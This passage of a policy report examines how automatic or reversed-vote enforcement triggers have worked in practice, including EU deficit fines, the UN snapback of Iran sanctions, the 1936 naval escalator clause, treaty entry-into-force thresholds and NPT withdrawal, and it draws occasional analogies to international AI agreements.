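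The EU has since replaced the weighted votes with thresholds for the share of countries and the share of population. With 21 countries now using the euro, 20 would vote on a fine against one of them. Ordinary deficit decisions require 55 percent of the voting countries, or 11, representing 65 percent of the population. Ten countries can block such a decision, and so can three if they represent enough people, as Germany, France and any third country do. Under the 2011 regulation, rejecting a fine requires the EU treaty's stricter majority of 72 percent of the voting countries, or 15, again representing 65 percent of the population.

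| Smallest group that can stop a fine | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vote weights of 2011, Germany accused, 16 countries voting | 2 | 8 |
| Present rules, 20 countries voting | 3 | 15 |

The change was large enough to raise legal doubts. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* (2014) examines whether lawmakers could introduce it without amending the EU's treaties.

Seng and Biesenbender also predicted how governments would vote by placing the euro countries on a scale from lenient to strict, using figures such as debts, deficits, borrowing costs and the number of years each had broken the deficit limit. Under the old rule, Spain, in the middle of the scale, would have cast the deciding vote on a sanction against Greece. Under the new rule, Austria, which was much stricter, would cast it. They concluded that the Commission would be able to get tougher sanctions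 approved. Their calculation of the votes was sound, but they assumed that the Commission would always want strict enforcement.

### Spain and Portugal in 2016

Sacher interviewed 30 officials and read the records of the Commission's meetings to study four occasions after the reform when sanctions were possible. These involved Belgium in 2013, France in 2015, Spain and Portugal in 2016, and Italy in 2018, and none of the five countries paid anything.

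Spain and Portugal came closest to being fined. In July 2016 the ministers decided that neither had taken effective action, which meant the Commission had to make a recommendation about fines. Both governments sent reasoned requests that described their past reforms and promised new measures.

At a meeting of the commissioners on July 20, Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president, suggested fines well below 0.2 percent of GDP. On July 27, he warned of the precedent that cancelling the fines could set. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, replied that even a symbolic fine would take tens or hundreds of millions of euros out of the Spanish and Portuguese economies. He also feared that people in both countries would take it as criticism for not having made enough sacrifices, and turn against the EU. Most commissioners agreed with him, and the Commission recommended cancelling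 both fines.

The reversed vote now favored leniency. The Commission's recommendation stands unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it, so ministers who wanted a fine would have needed that majority to restore the fine.

The finding against Spain and Portugal also obliged the Commission to propose suspending part of their EU development funds, and Dombrovskis told his colleagues that they had no discretion. But the Commission had to consult the European Parliament, where most of the members who took part opposed a suspension. Meanwhile both governments reported new budget measures, including a Portuguese spending freeze worth 0.25 percent of GDP, and the funds were never suspended.

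When the EU rewrote its fiscal rules in 2024, it lowered the fines in its deficit procedure to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action. A smaller fine may be easier for the Commission to recommend, for the same reason that governments accept a short hold more readily than a long stop. In July 2024 the Council opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. This is an early step, which the Council had taken many times before without eventually imposing a fine. In 2025 it went further and found that Romania had not taken effective action, but Romania cannot be fined under these rules because it does not use the euro.

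### Where the discretion went

One explanation for the lack of fines is that the reform moved discretion from the ministers to the Commission. The ministers can no longer easily block a fine the Commission recommends, but the Commission can choose not to recommend one.

Most of Sacher's cases cannot test this explanation, because most governments opposed sanctions too. The Commission may only have done what the ministers would have done. The development funds case is better evidence, because the Commission held back even though governments pressed it to carry out the suspension. Baerg and Hallerberg also found that finance ministers weakened few Commission drafts after 2011. This fits the explanation, since ministers seem to have interfered less and there were still no fines. However, the data end in 2013, and the debt crisis may have made ministers stricter for a while.

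Surprisingly, the Commission grew lenient once its recommendations became hard to block. In 2003, when ministers could easily block them, it had pushed for strict measures against two of the EU's largest members. Sacher attributes the change to commissioners' view that their job is to keep governments cooperative and that punishment is inappropriate once a government has made some effort. Commissioners may also have felt more responsible for the result. The Commission risks little by recommending strict measures if ministers are likely to soften them, but after 2011 it had to assume that a government would pay any fine it recommended.

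Seikel (2016) also thought the reform would strengthen the Commission's discretion, but he expected this to hurt debtor countries. He thought reversed voting made economic and social policy subordinate to austerity, because creditor governments already had more power than debtors. The threat of a fine can be enough to make a government cut spending, so the absence of fines does not refute him. In every case Sacher studied, governments promised further measures when the Commission pressed them. But he also found that the measures and their results often fell far short of what the Commission had recommended, and it was hard to tell whether its pressure had caused them.

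### Why the results differed

A WTO ruling is harder to reject than an EU fine because every WTO member must agree to reject it, while about three-quarters of EU members can reject a fine. This difference cannot explain the two systems' records, because WTO members have never come close to unanimously rejecting a ruling one of them had won, and EU ministers have not had a fine for an excessive deficit to vote down.

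A more important difference is who has to act first. At the WTO, a country that believes it is losing money files the complaint, and if it wins and the loser does not comply, it can ask to retaliate. No official has to judge whether enforcement would be wise. In the EU, that judgment falls to the Commission, which loses nothing directly when a deficit continues and will need the same government's cooperation next year. (The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran resembled the WTO's arrangement here, since one dissatisfied government could start it.)

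WTO and EU findings also differ. WTO panelists decide whether a country broke a trade rule, and they do not have to consider how the ruling will affect its economy or its next election. EU ministers have to judge how hard a government tried before they can find that it took no "effective action", and they are judging colleagues who may later do the same to them.

The two systems' penalties also work differently. WTO retaliation may not exceed the harm the winner of a dispute has suffered, and the winner decides whether to retaliate. An EU deficit fine takes money from a government that is already short of it. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have cost Spain more than €2 billion in 2016.

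The EU has imposed fines under the 2011 regulation, but for a different offense. Article 8 allows the Council to fine a country that misreports its deficit or debt, and the Council fined Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018. The amounts were far smaller, at about €19 million for Spain, and the Commission could investigate what officials had done with the figures. The reversed vote did not apply to these fines, because Article 8 requires the Council to approve them by an ordinary vote. With a clear offense and a modest penalty, the Commission was willing to recommend a fine and the ministers were willing to adopt it.

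Reversing the final vote helps only if somebody is willing to start the process and nobody can disable it before the vote. The WTO's drafters met the first requirement by letting the injured country start a case. They met the second for panels by having the Director-General choose the panelists when the two sides cannot agree. If they had given the Director-General the same power over appeal judges, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by withholding its consent to new appointments.

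## What happened when nuclear safeguards breaches were meant to trigger a response?

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Under its Statute, the agency reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. For Iran alone, the Council added a snapback in 2015 that no veto could stop. Governments completed the snapback in September 2025 and the ordinary referral of Iran in September 2026. Neither has so far brought inspectors back to the sites that matter most.

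### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens after a breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the process into steps and notes that the Board of Governors, the agency's council of 35 governments, can take its own steps all at once or one at a time.

| Step | Who takes it | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Report non-compliance to the Director General | Inspectors | Duty |
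| Pass the report to the Board | Director General | Duty |
| Find that non-compliance has occurred | Board | Judgment, by majority vote |
| Call on the country to remedy it | Board | Duty, once the Board has made the finding |
| Report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | Board | Duty, with no deadline |
| Cut off the agency's assistance | Board | Choice, if the country does not remedy the breach |
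| Demand compliance or impose sanctions | Security Council | Choice, subject to veto |

On paper, once the Board finds non-compliance, the steps leading to the Security Council are nearly automatic. But the Board can decline to make that finding. In 2004 South Korea disclosed enrichment experiments it had hidden from the agency, and the Board expressed serious concern but never found non-compliance. A study by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

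The Board has also acted as if it could choose when to make a required report. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but put off the report. It did the same on June 12, 2025, with a resolution that "defers the timing and content of the report" required by the Statute, as the UK government (2025) told the other members. A year later, the Board demanded access to Iran's sites and an account of its uranium but again made no referral, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Board made the referral in a separate resolution that September, The Express Tribune (2026) reports.

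| Country | Starting point | Report to the Security Council | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | February 1993: the Director General demands a special inspection | April 1, 1993 | 7 weeks |
| North Korea | End of December 2002: North Korea expels the inspectors | February 12, 2003 | 6 weeks |
| Iran | June 2003: the Director General reports that Iran has failed to meet its obligations | February 4, 2006 | 32 months |
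| Iran | June 12, 2025: the Board finds non-compliance | September 9, 2026 | 15 months |

North Korea refused inspections outright, which left the Board little to discuss. Iran kept letting inspectors in after 2003 and negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which persuaded it to suspend enrichment for much of the next two years. If the Board had been required to report Iran at once, the Europeans would have lost the threat of a referral, one of the few things they had to bargain with. The Board's 32-month delay in reporting Iran was therefore partly a deliberate use of its discretion.

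Despite a quick referral, the Security Council was slow to act on North Korea. In 1993 it asked the country to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the NPT, and in 2003 it adopted nothing. It imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb. The Council moved faster with Iran. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and that December it imposed sanctions, 42 months after the Director General's first report. More sanctions followed up to 2010, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' requirements.

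The September 2026 referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes and joined Iran in stating that the referral "lacks a legal basis."

### A veto in reverse

The snapback was a way around this problem. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its program and other governments lifted sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the limits, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records, and wrote a return route into the same text. Under the UN Security Council's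 *Resolution 2231* (2015), it has four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the six sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

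A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Normally a veto protects the country that faces sanctions. Here the members vote on a resolution to continue relief, so a veto ends the relief. A permanent member that wants sanctions back can give notice and then cast the veto itself, and Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to keep the relief in place. For France, the United Kingdom and the United States, the arrangement was as strong as negative consensus at the WTO, since relief could not continue without the complainant's consent. Germany, which has no veto, would have needed one of them to veto the resolution or at least seven members to withhold their support.

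The drafters also reversed the default for routine business. If the deal's participants recommended allowing a nuclear sale to Iran, the recommendation stood unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days.

They did not define "significant non-performance", and they hardly needed to, because the complaining state only has to say it believes the condition is met. No other state has to agree. The same state can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) explained to companies in *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* that returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful under the deal.

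The resolution was to expire on October 18, 2025, and Iran's nuclear program was to leave the Council's agenda the same day, unless the old sanctions had come back first.

### Who could give notice

Resolution 2231 names the deal's participants as China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. It gives the right of notice only to a "participant State", which excludes the EU, and has no rule for a state that leaves the deal.

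The United States left the deal in May 2018. It could have used the snapback before leaving, when its standing was beyond dispute, but it relied on its own sanctions instead. In August 2020 it gave notice to trigger the snapback. It argued legally, in a document published by the United Nations (2020), that the list gave "the United States" a fixed right, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not alter a binding resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant in it.

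Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the American move. The Council's president took no action on the notice, so the members never voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief in place. The United States declared the sanctions restored that September, but almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American reading of the text was serious, but the drafters had not said who decides whether a notice is valid. In practice, the other members decided by ignoring the notice. A joint AI project would have the same problem if a member that had stopped paying its share declared that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

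### Thirty days in 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, and stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) could have given notice throughout, but they waited until August 2025. Part of the reason is probably that Iran had said it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal, a statement noted in Resolution 2231. The E3 spent years trying to revive the deal, and giving notice would have ended it.

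The expiry date forced the E3 to decide whether to give notice. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its safeguards obligations and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium. A meeting in Geneva on August 25 produced no agreement, and the E3 gave notice on August 28, 51 days before the deadline.

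This time the president of the Council, South Korea, introduced the required draft on September 8, as Security Council Report (2025) describes. On September 19, four members voted in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

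Russia and China then proposed extending the deadline by six months, to April 18, 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's summary, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). Their draft failed too on September 26, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The sanctions were due to return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the start of September 28, the evening of September 27 in New York. They include a freeze on Iranian assets, embargoes on arms and missile technology, and bans on testing ballistic missiles and enriching uranium.

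The process took 30 days after the E3 gave notice, but it ended more than four and a half years after Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021. That was longer than the ordinary route took between 2003 and 2006. The reversed vote removed the delay inside the Security Council, but governments could still wait to start the process.

### Did the sanctions legally return?

Russia, China and Iran hold that the UN sanctions never returned. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, set out the Russian case before the E3 gave notice. He argued that the deal and the resolution form a single document, so a complaint must first go through the deal's dispute procedure. That procedure starts in the Joint Commission, where the participants meet, and may then go to their foreign ministers or a three-person advisory board. The E3 had invoked it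 in January 2020, but the Joint Commission never decided to open it, and the participants never settled basic matters such as when the time limits begin and which days count toward them.

Polyanskiy also argued that the E3 had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves. They had promised to lift further sanctions on October 18, 2023, but left them in place. He cited an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice for the principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while not meeting its own obligations. On this view, Iran's breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and they began only after Iran had complied for another year.

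The E3 replied that they had met every condition in the text. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) collects the letters from both sides. In theirs, the E3 pointed out that the deal's coordinator had confirmed the start of the dispute procedure on the day they invoked it. They could also rely on IAEA figures showing that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and had accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile. The United States, which voted with them, called the returning sanctions narrow in scope and said diplomacy could still lead to their removal.

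The text favors the E3 on procedure. It requires notice from a participant, based on that participant's own belief, and only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure. The Russian reading would also let any participant block a snapback by refusing to open a dispute in the Joint Commission, which would restore the veto that the drafters had worked hard to remove.

The argument about broken promises is harder to dismiss. In 2020 the E3 themselves argued that a state could lose the right to give notice through its conduct toward the deal, although they could answer that the United States had left the deal and they had not. No court has ruled on any of this.

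The two sides also disagree about whether the resolution expired. Security Council Report (2026) explains that, in the view of Russia, China and Iran, it ended on October 18, 2025, which removed the whole subject from the Council's agenda. The E3 hold that it did not expire, because the resolution cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have come back. Each position follows from that side's view of the notice, so the resolution cannot settle the dispute.

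The UN Secretariat told member states, over Iran's objection, that the old resolutions applied again, and most Council members have since acted on that basis. Most governments therefore accept that the trigger had its legal effect. Two permanent members and Iran deny this, and they did not need a vote to take that position.

### Did anyone enforce them?

UN sanctions depend partly on a committee of Council members that oversees them and a panel of experts that investigates and reports on evasion. The committee for Iran is called the 1737 Committee, after the resolution that created it. In the Western view, the snapback restored the committee and panel along with the sanctions. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the think tank FDD, told RFE/RL (2025) after the September 26 vote that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel.

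Security Council members must approve the experts by consensus, and for a year they failed to agree on any (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), although the UN Secretary-General had proposed names. The dispute also spread to the Council's other business. By August, the members had still not agreed on who would lead their committees in 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

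Russia and China could not keep the subject off the Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. At one meeting in 2026 they opposed the agenda and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to a UN record. They could still stop the committee from working, though. At the same meeting, the United States complained that two members were blocking the report the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days.

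The committee has no fixed term, but the panel's mandate was due to expire on September 26, 2026. On September 17 the United States proposed extending it by a year. The vote was again 11 to 2 with the same two abstentions, but because this was an ordinary resolution, the votes against by Russia and China were vetoes. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the snapback illegal and the proposal therefore baseless. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

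Two votes were enough to end the monitoring, although four had failed to keep the sanctions away a year earlier. The snapback's drafters had made the same mistake as the WTO's negotiators had made with the appeal judges.

Western governments have looked for substitutes. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the United States told the Council it would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on getting a committee chair and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies. By October 1 it was also seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Several governments set a precedent for such a body when they formed their own monitoring team after a Russian veto ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

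For now, enforcement is up to each government. The United Kingdom told the General Assembly on October 1 that the sanctions are "fully in force" and bind every member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The EU restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback, and the United States had never dropped those it reimposed in 2018. Russia and China deny that there are any UN sanctions to enforce. The governments that wanted the sanctions therefore apply them most strictly, and it is hard to say how much the snapback added to the pressure Iran was already under.

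### Did Iran change course?

Iran made some concessions while under this threat. In late August 2025 it let inspectors back into the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On September 9, halfway through the 30 days, its foreign minister and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The E3 thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

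After the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). It did not carry out its threat to leave the NPT. This fits the idea that the snapback was more useful as a threat than as a punishment, although Iran's concessions were small and it may have had other reasons for making them.

The period is a poor test of what sanctions can do, because Iran had already suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks of June 2025, three months before the snapback, and the United States has been at war with it for most of 2026. Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the attacks, and that the United States could use the inspectors' findings to choose new targets.

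At the Board's meeting in November 2026, ten weeks after the referral, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, from before the strikes, was 440.9 kilograms, and Iran has not said what happened to the material.

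Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The snapback makes such an agreement harder to write because its drafters included no provision for lifting the sanctions a second time. Polyanskiy had raised this objection before the notice, saying that the old sanctions would return indefinitely. To lift them, the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and Russia and China would have to vote to end sanctions that they say do not exist.

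## Can a treaty change its own obligations when a condition is met?

Security Council sanctions bind Iran because the UN Charter gives the Council power over every member state. Few treaties have a body with that kind of power. Governments can instead write conditional changes into the treaty itself, so that its obligations loosen, begin or tighten when a specified event occurs. Naval powers were already doing this in the 1930s.

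### Battleships and the escalator clause

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the conference that January and had promised nothing. The three governments wanted a limit among themselves, but none wanted to be held to it while Japan built larger ships. Article 25, known as the escalator clause, was their answer. In the text given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it works in four steps:

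1. A country outside the treaty authorizes, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A party that thinks its national security requires it to exceed them too notifies the others, stating how far it will go and why.
3. The parties consult, with the aim of keeping the departures as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every party may exceed the limits until the treaty expires, unless they have agreed otherwise.

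Article 4 had a simpler conditional clause. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept this by April 1, 1937, the limit would be 16 inches. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that Japan had declined on March 27 (Hansard, 1937). Nobody disputed the result, because it depended only on whether each government had agreed by the date. Washington asked the other powers that June whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway, but the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* already treats the lower limit as having failed.

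The escalator clause was harder to apply because its condition depended on which ships Japan was building, and Japan kept that secret. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances. Japan refused a week later, according to Hansard (1938). It replied that there was "no logical reasoning" in assuming that it was building oversized ships just because it did not supply information, as reported in a newspaper held by the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

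In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Cordell Hull privately admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded the limits. He still wanted to invoke the clause because he thought Japan's silence itself affected American security.

*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes a disagreement about this within the U.S. government. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had built or authorized such ships. He preferred Article 26, which required only a "change of circumstances". But Article 26 let a party revise only its building program for the current year, and the Navy wanted larger battleships, which only Article 25 allowed. The United States used Article 25. Its officials had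 first chosen the outcome they wanted and then looked for a way to meet the condition.

Britain's note, as reported in Papers Past's *Naval Force*, said it had received reports that Japan was building or had authorized ships over the 35,000-ton limit. Because Japan would not deny the reports, Britain said it had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct." The American note was similar. Neither government had to persuade a tribunal or win a vote, since the clause let each party decide for itself whether the condition had been met. Given the same facts, France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

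The finding was correct. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. But Britain and the United States were partly lucky, because a country that wasn't building such ships might also have kept quiet. Japanese naval circles argued plausibly that a weaker navy can't safely reveal its plans. If a treaty limiting AI included a similar clause for ending its limits, its members would have to decide how much to infer from a rival's secrecy.

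In March, Hull had wanted no upper limit on battleships, but British objections during the consultations led him to accept one of 45,000 tons. Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* calls this the lowest limit the United States could accept. Hull later told the ambassador by telegram to offer Britain a choice between that limit and complete freedom for everyone. This was a strong position, because if the talks failed, the clause would give the Americans complete freedom after three months.

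On June 30, as the three months ran out, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that day that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard). The *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* took effect on the day it was signed (UK Parliament, 1938). It lasted 14 months, until Britain suspended the treaty on September 3, 1939, under a separate clause for wartime, in a note that the U.S. State Department (1939) passed on.

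### Counting states or naming them

A treaty usually binds nobody until enough governments have ratified it, or formally accepted it, often after a vote in parliament. Drafters must define "enough", and their choice can matter more than anything else in the text.

The Paris Agreement on climate change was to take effect 30 days after ratification by at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, under the article quoted in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016). Bioenergy International (2016) reports that 60 parties had ratified by September 21, 2016, and that the total reached 74 parties with 58.82 percent of emissions on October 5. The agreement took effect on November 4, less than 11 months after governments adopted it, which the United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016) calls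 "extremely swift".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the drafters chose the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

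More ratifications from other states don't bring the treaty closer to taking effect. When Johnson (2013) asked in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* why the treaty was not in force, 159 states had ratified it. Twenty more have ratified it since then, but it is now one state further from taking effect because Russia withdrew its ratification.

Each state on the list has a veto, since no other state can ratify in its place. A long list is risky even when every state on it is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, and some states wait for a rival to ratify first.

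If a treaty takes effect once enough states join, others can make up for one that stays out. Blocking the Paris Agreement would have required states with more than 45 percent of emissions to stay out. In the figures the UN used, China had about 20 percent, the United States 18 and Russia 7.5, so those three could just have blocked it together, but no two countries could. A government that held out would have gained little, because the agreement would have taken effect and its members would have begun writing the detailed rules without it.

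A count can still give one country a veto if the thing it measures is concentrated in a few countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier climate treaty, also required 55 states and 55 percent of emissions, but it counted only the emissions of industrialized countries. The United States had 36 percent of those and Russia 17. Once the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect until Russia joined, which delayed it until February 2005. A treaty that counted shares of the world's AI computing would have the same weakness.

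India objected to the CTBT's list from the beginning. According to *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India called the provision unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, and refused to join a consensus on the draft. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which could adopt it without India's agreement and did. But the text listed India among the states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, so adopting it gave India a second veto, which nobody has found a way to bypass. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on speeding up entry into force, and they held 13 between 1999 and 2023, but a conference cannot remove a state from the list.

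The drafters named states because a test ban that left out several countries able to test might have been worth little, and because the list meant that the treaty wouldn't bind any government before it bound its rivals. Paris was also easier to join, because each government sets its own target for cutting emissions. So the count explains only part of the difference in speed. The CTBT has still been of some use. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But until the treaty enters into force, its members cannot demand an on-site inspection of a suspected test, and in late 2025 both Russia and the United States threatened to resume testing.

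### Tightening the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its drafters expected the science to change faster than governments could ratify new treaties, so Article 2.9 lets the parties adjust the limits without ratification. Expert panels assess the science and technology at least every four years. Any party may then propose an adjustment, which must reach the others six months before the meeting that considers it. If the meeting adopts the proposal, the new limit binds every party, including those that opposed it, normally six months after the official notice goes out.

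The parties must try for consensus first. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so no single government can block one. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to agree.

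The parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it seven times between 1990 and 2018. The first two adjustments had the largest effect. The original protocol required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. The 1990 adjustment required them to stop almost entirely by 2000, and the 1992 adjustment moved that date to 1996. In 2007 the parties brought forward developing countries' main deadline for phasing out HCFCs, a less damaging substitute, from 2040 to 2030.

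At the London meeting in 1990, the parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment, which allows a direct comparison with ordinary treaty-making. The adjustment took effect for all parties in March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals, needed 20 ratifications and took effect in August 1992, only for the states that had ratified it.

That amendment was necessary because an adjustment can change only the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. For the same reason, the parties had to negotiate another amendment, at Kigali in 2016, and get governments to ratify it before they could limit HFCs, which had replaced the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Adjustments bind governments under international law but don't necessarily change domestic law, and a US court has refused to enforce some other decisions of the parties. A government that dislikes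 an adjustment can leave the protocol with a year's notice.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is closer to an advance authorization than to a trigger, because a meeting still has to decide to tighten the limits, whatever measurements of the ozone layer show. In 1987 governments agreed that a large majority could decide for all of them on this narrow subject. A similar procedure would suit an AI capability threshold that needs revising for each generation of models. It worked for ozone partly because industry was developing substitutes and richer countries paid for much of the developing countries' transition, and both conditions may be missing for AI.

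### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

Many arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) quotes the CTBT's version, which requires six months' notice and an explanation. The NPT's wording is nearly the same, but it requires three months' notice, which must also go to the Security Council.

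The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge its own situation, and the treaty gives nobody the power to overrule that judgment. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not dispute that the treaty had ended.

North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its notice on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect.

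On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was lifting the suspension of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would be out the next day, since it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. Other governments disagreed about whether a state can count notice served before a suspension. If it cannot, a new three-month period would have run until April 10, 2003. Some also doubted that North Korea could escape its obligations by leaving after it had broken them.

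The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. At their spring 2003 meeting, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to decide whether to display it. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and North Korea refused. By then its legal status made little practical difference, because it had expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb.

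### What makes a clause fire as intended

| Clause | Could everyone see whether the condition was met? | Who could settle or block it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch gun limit | Yes | Any of five named powers | The limit became 16 inches |
| Escalator clause | No | Any party, for itself | The limit rose to 45,000 tons |
| Paris entry into force | Yes | Nobody | In force in under 11 months |
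| CTBT entry into force | Yes | Any of 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| NPT withdrawal | No | The departing state | Status still disputed |

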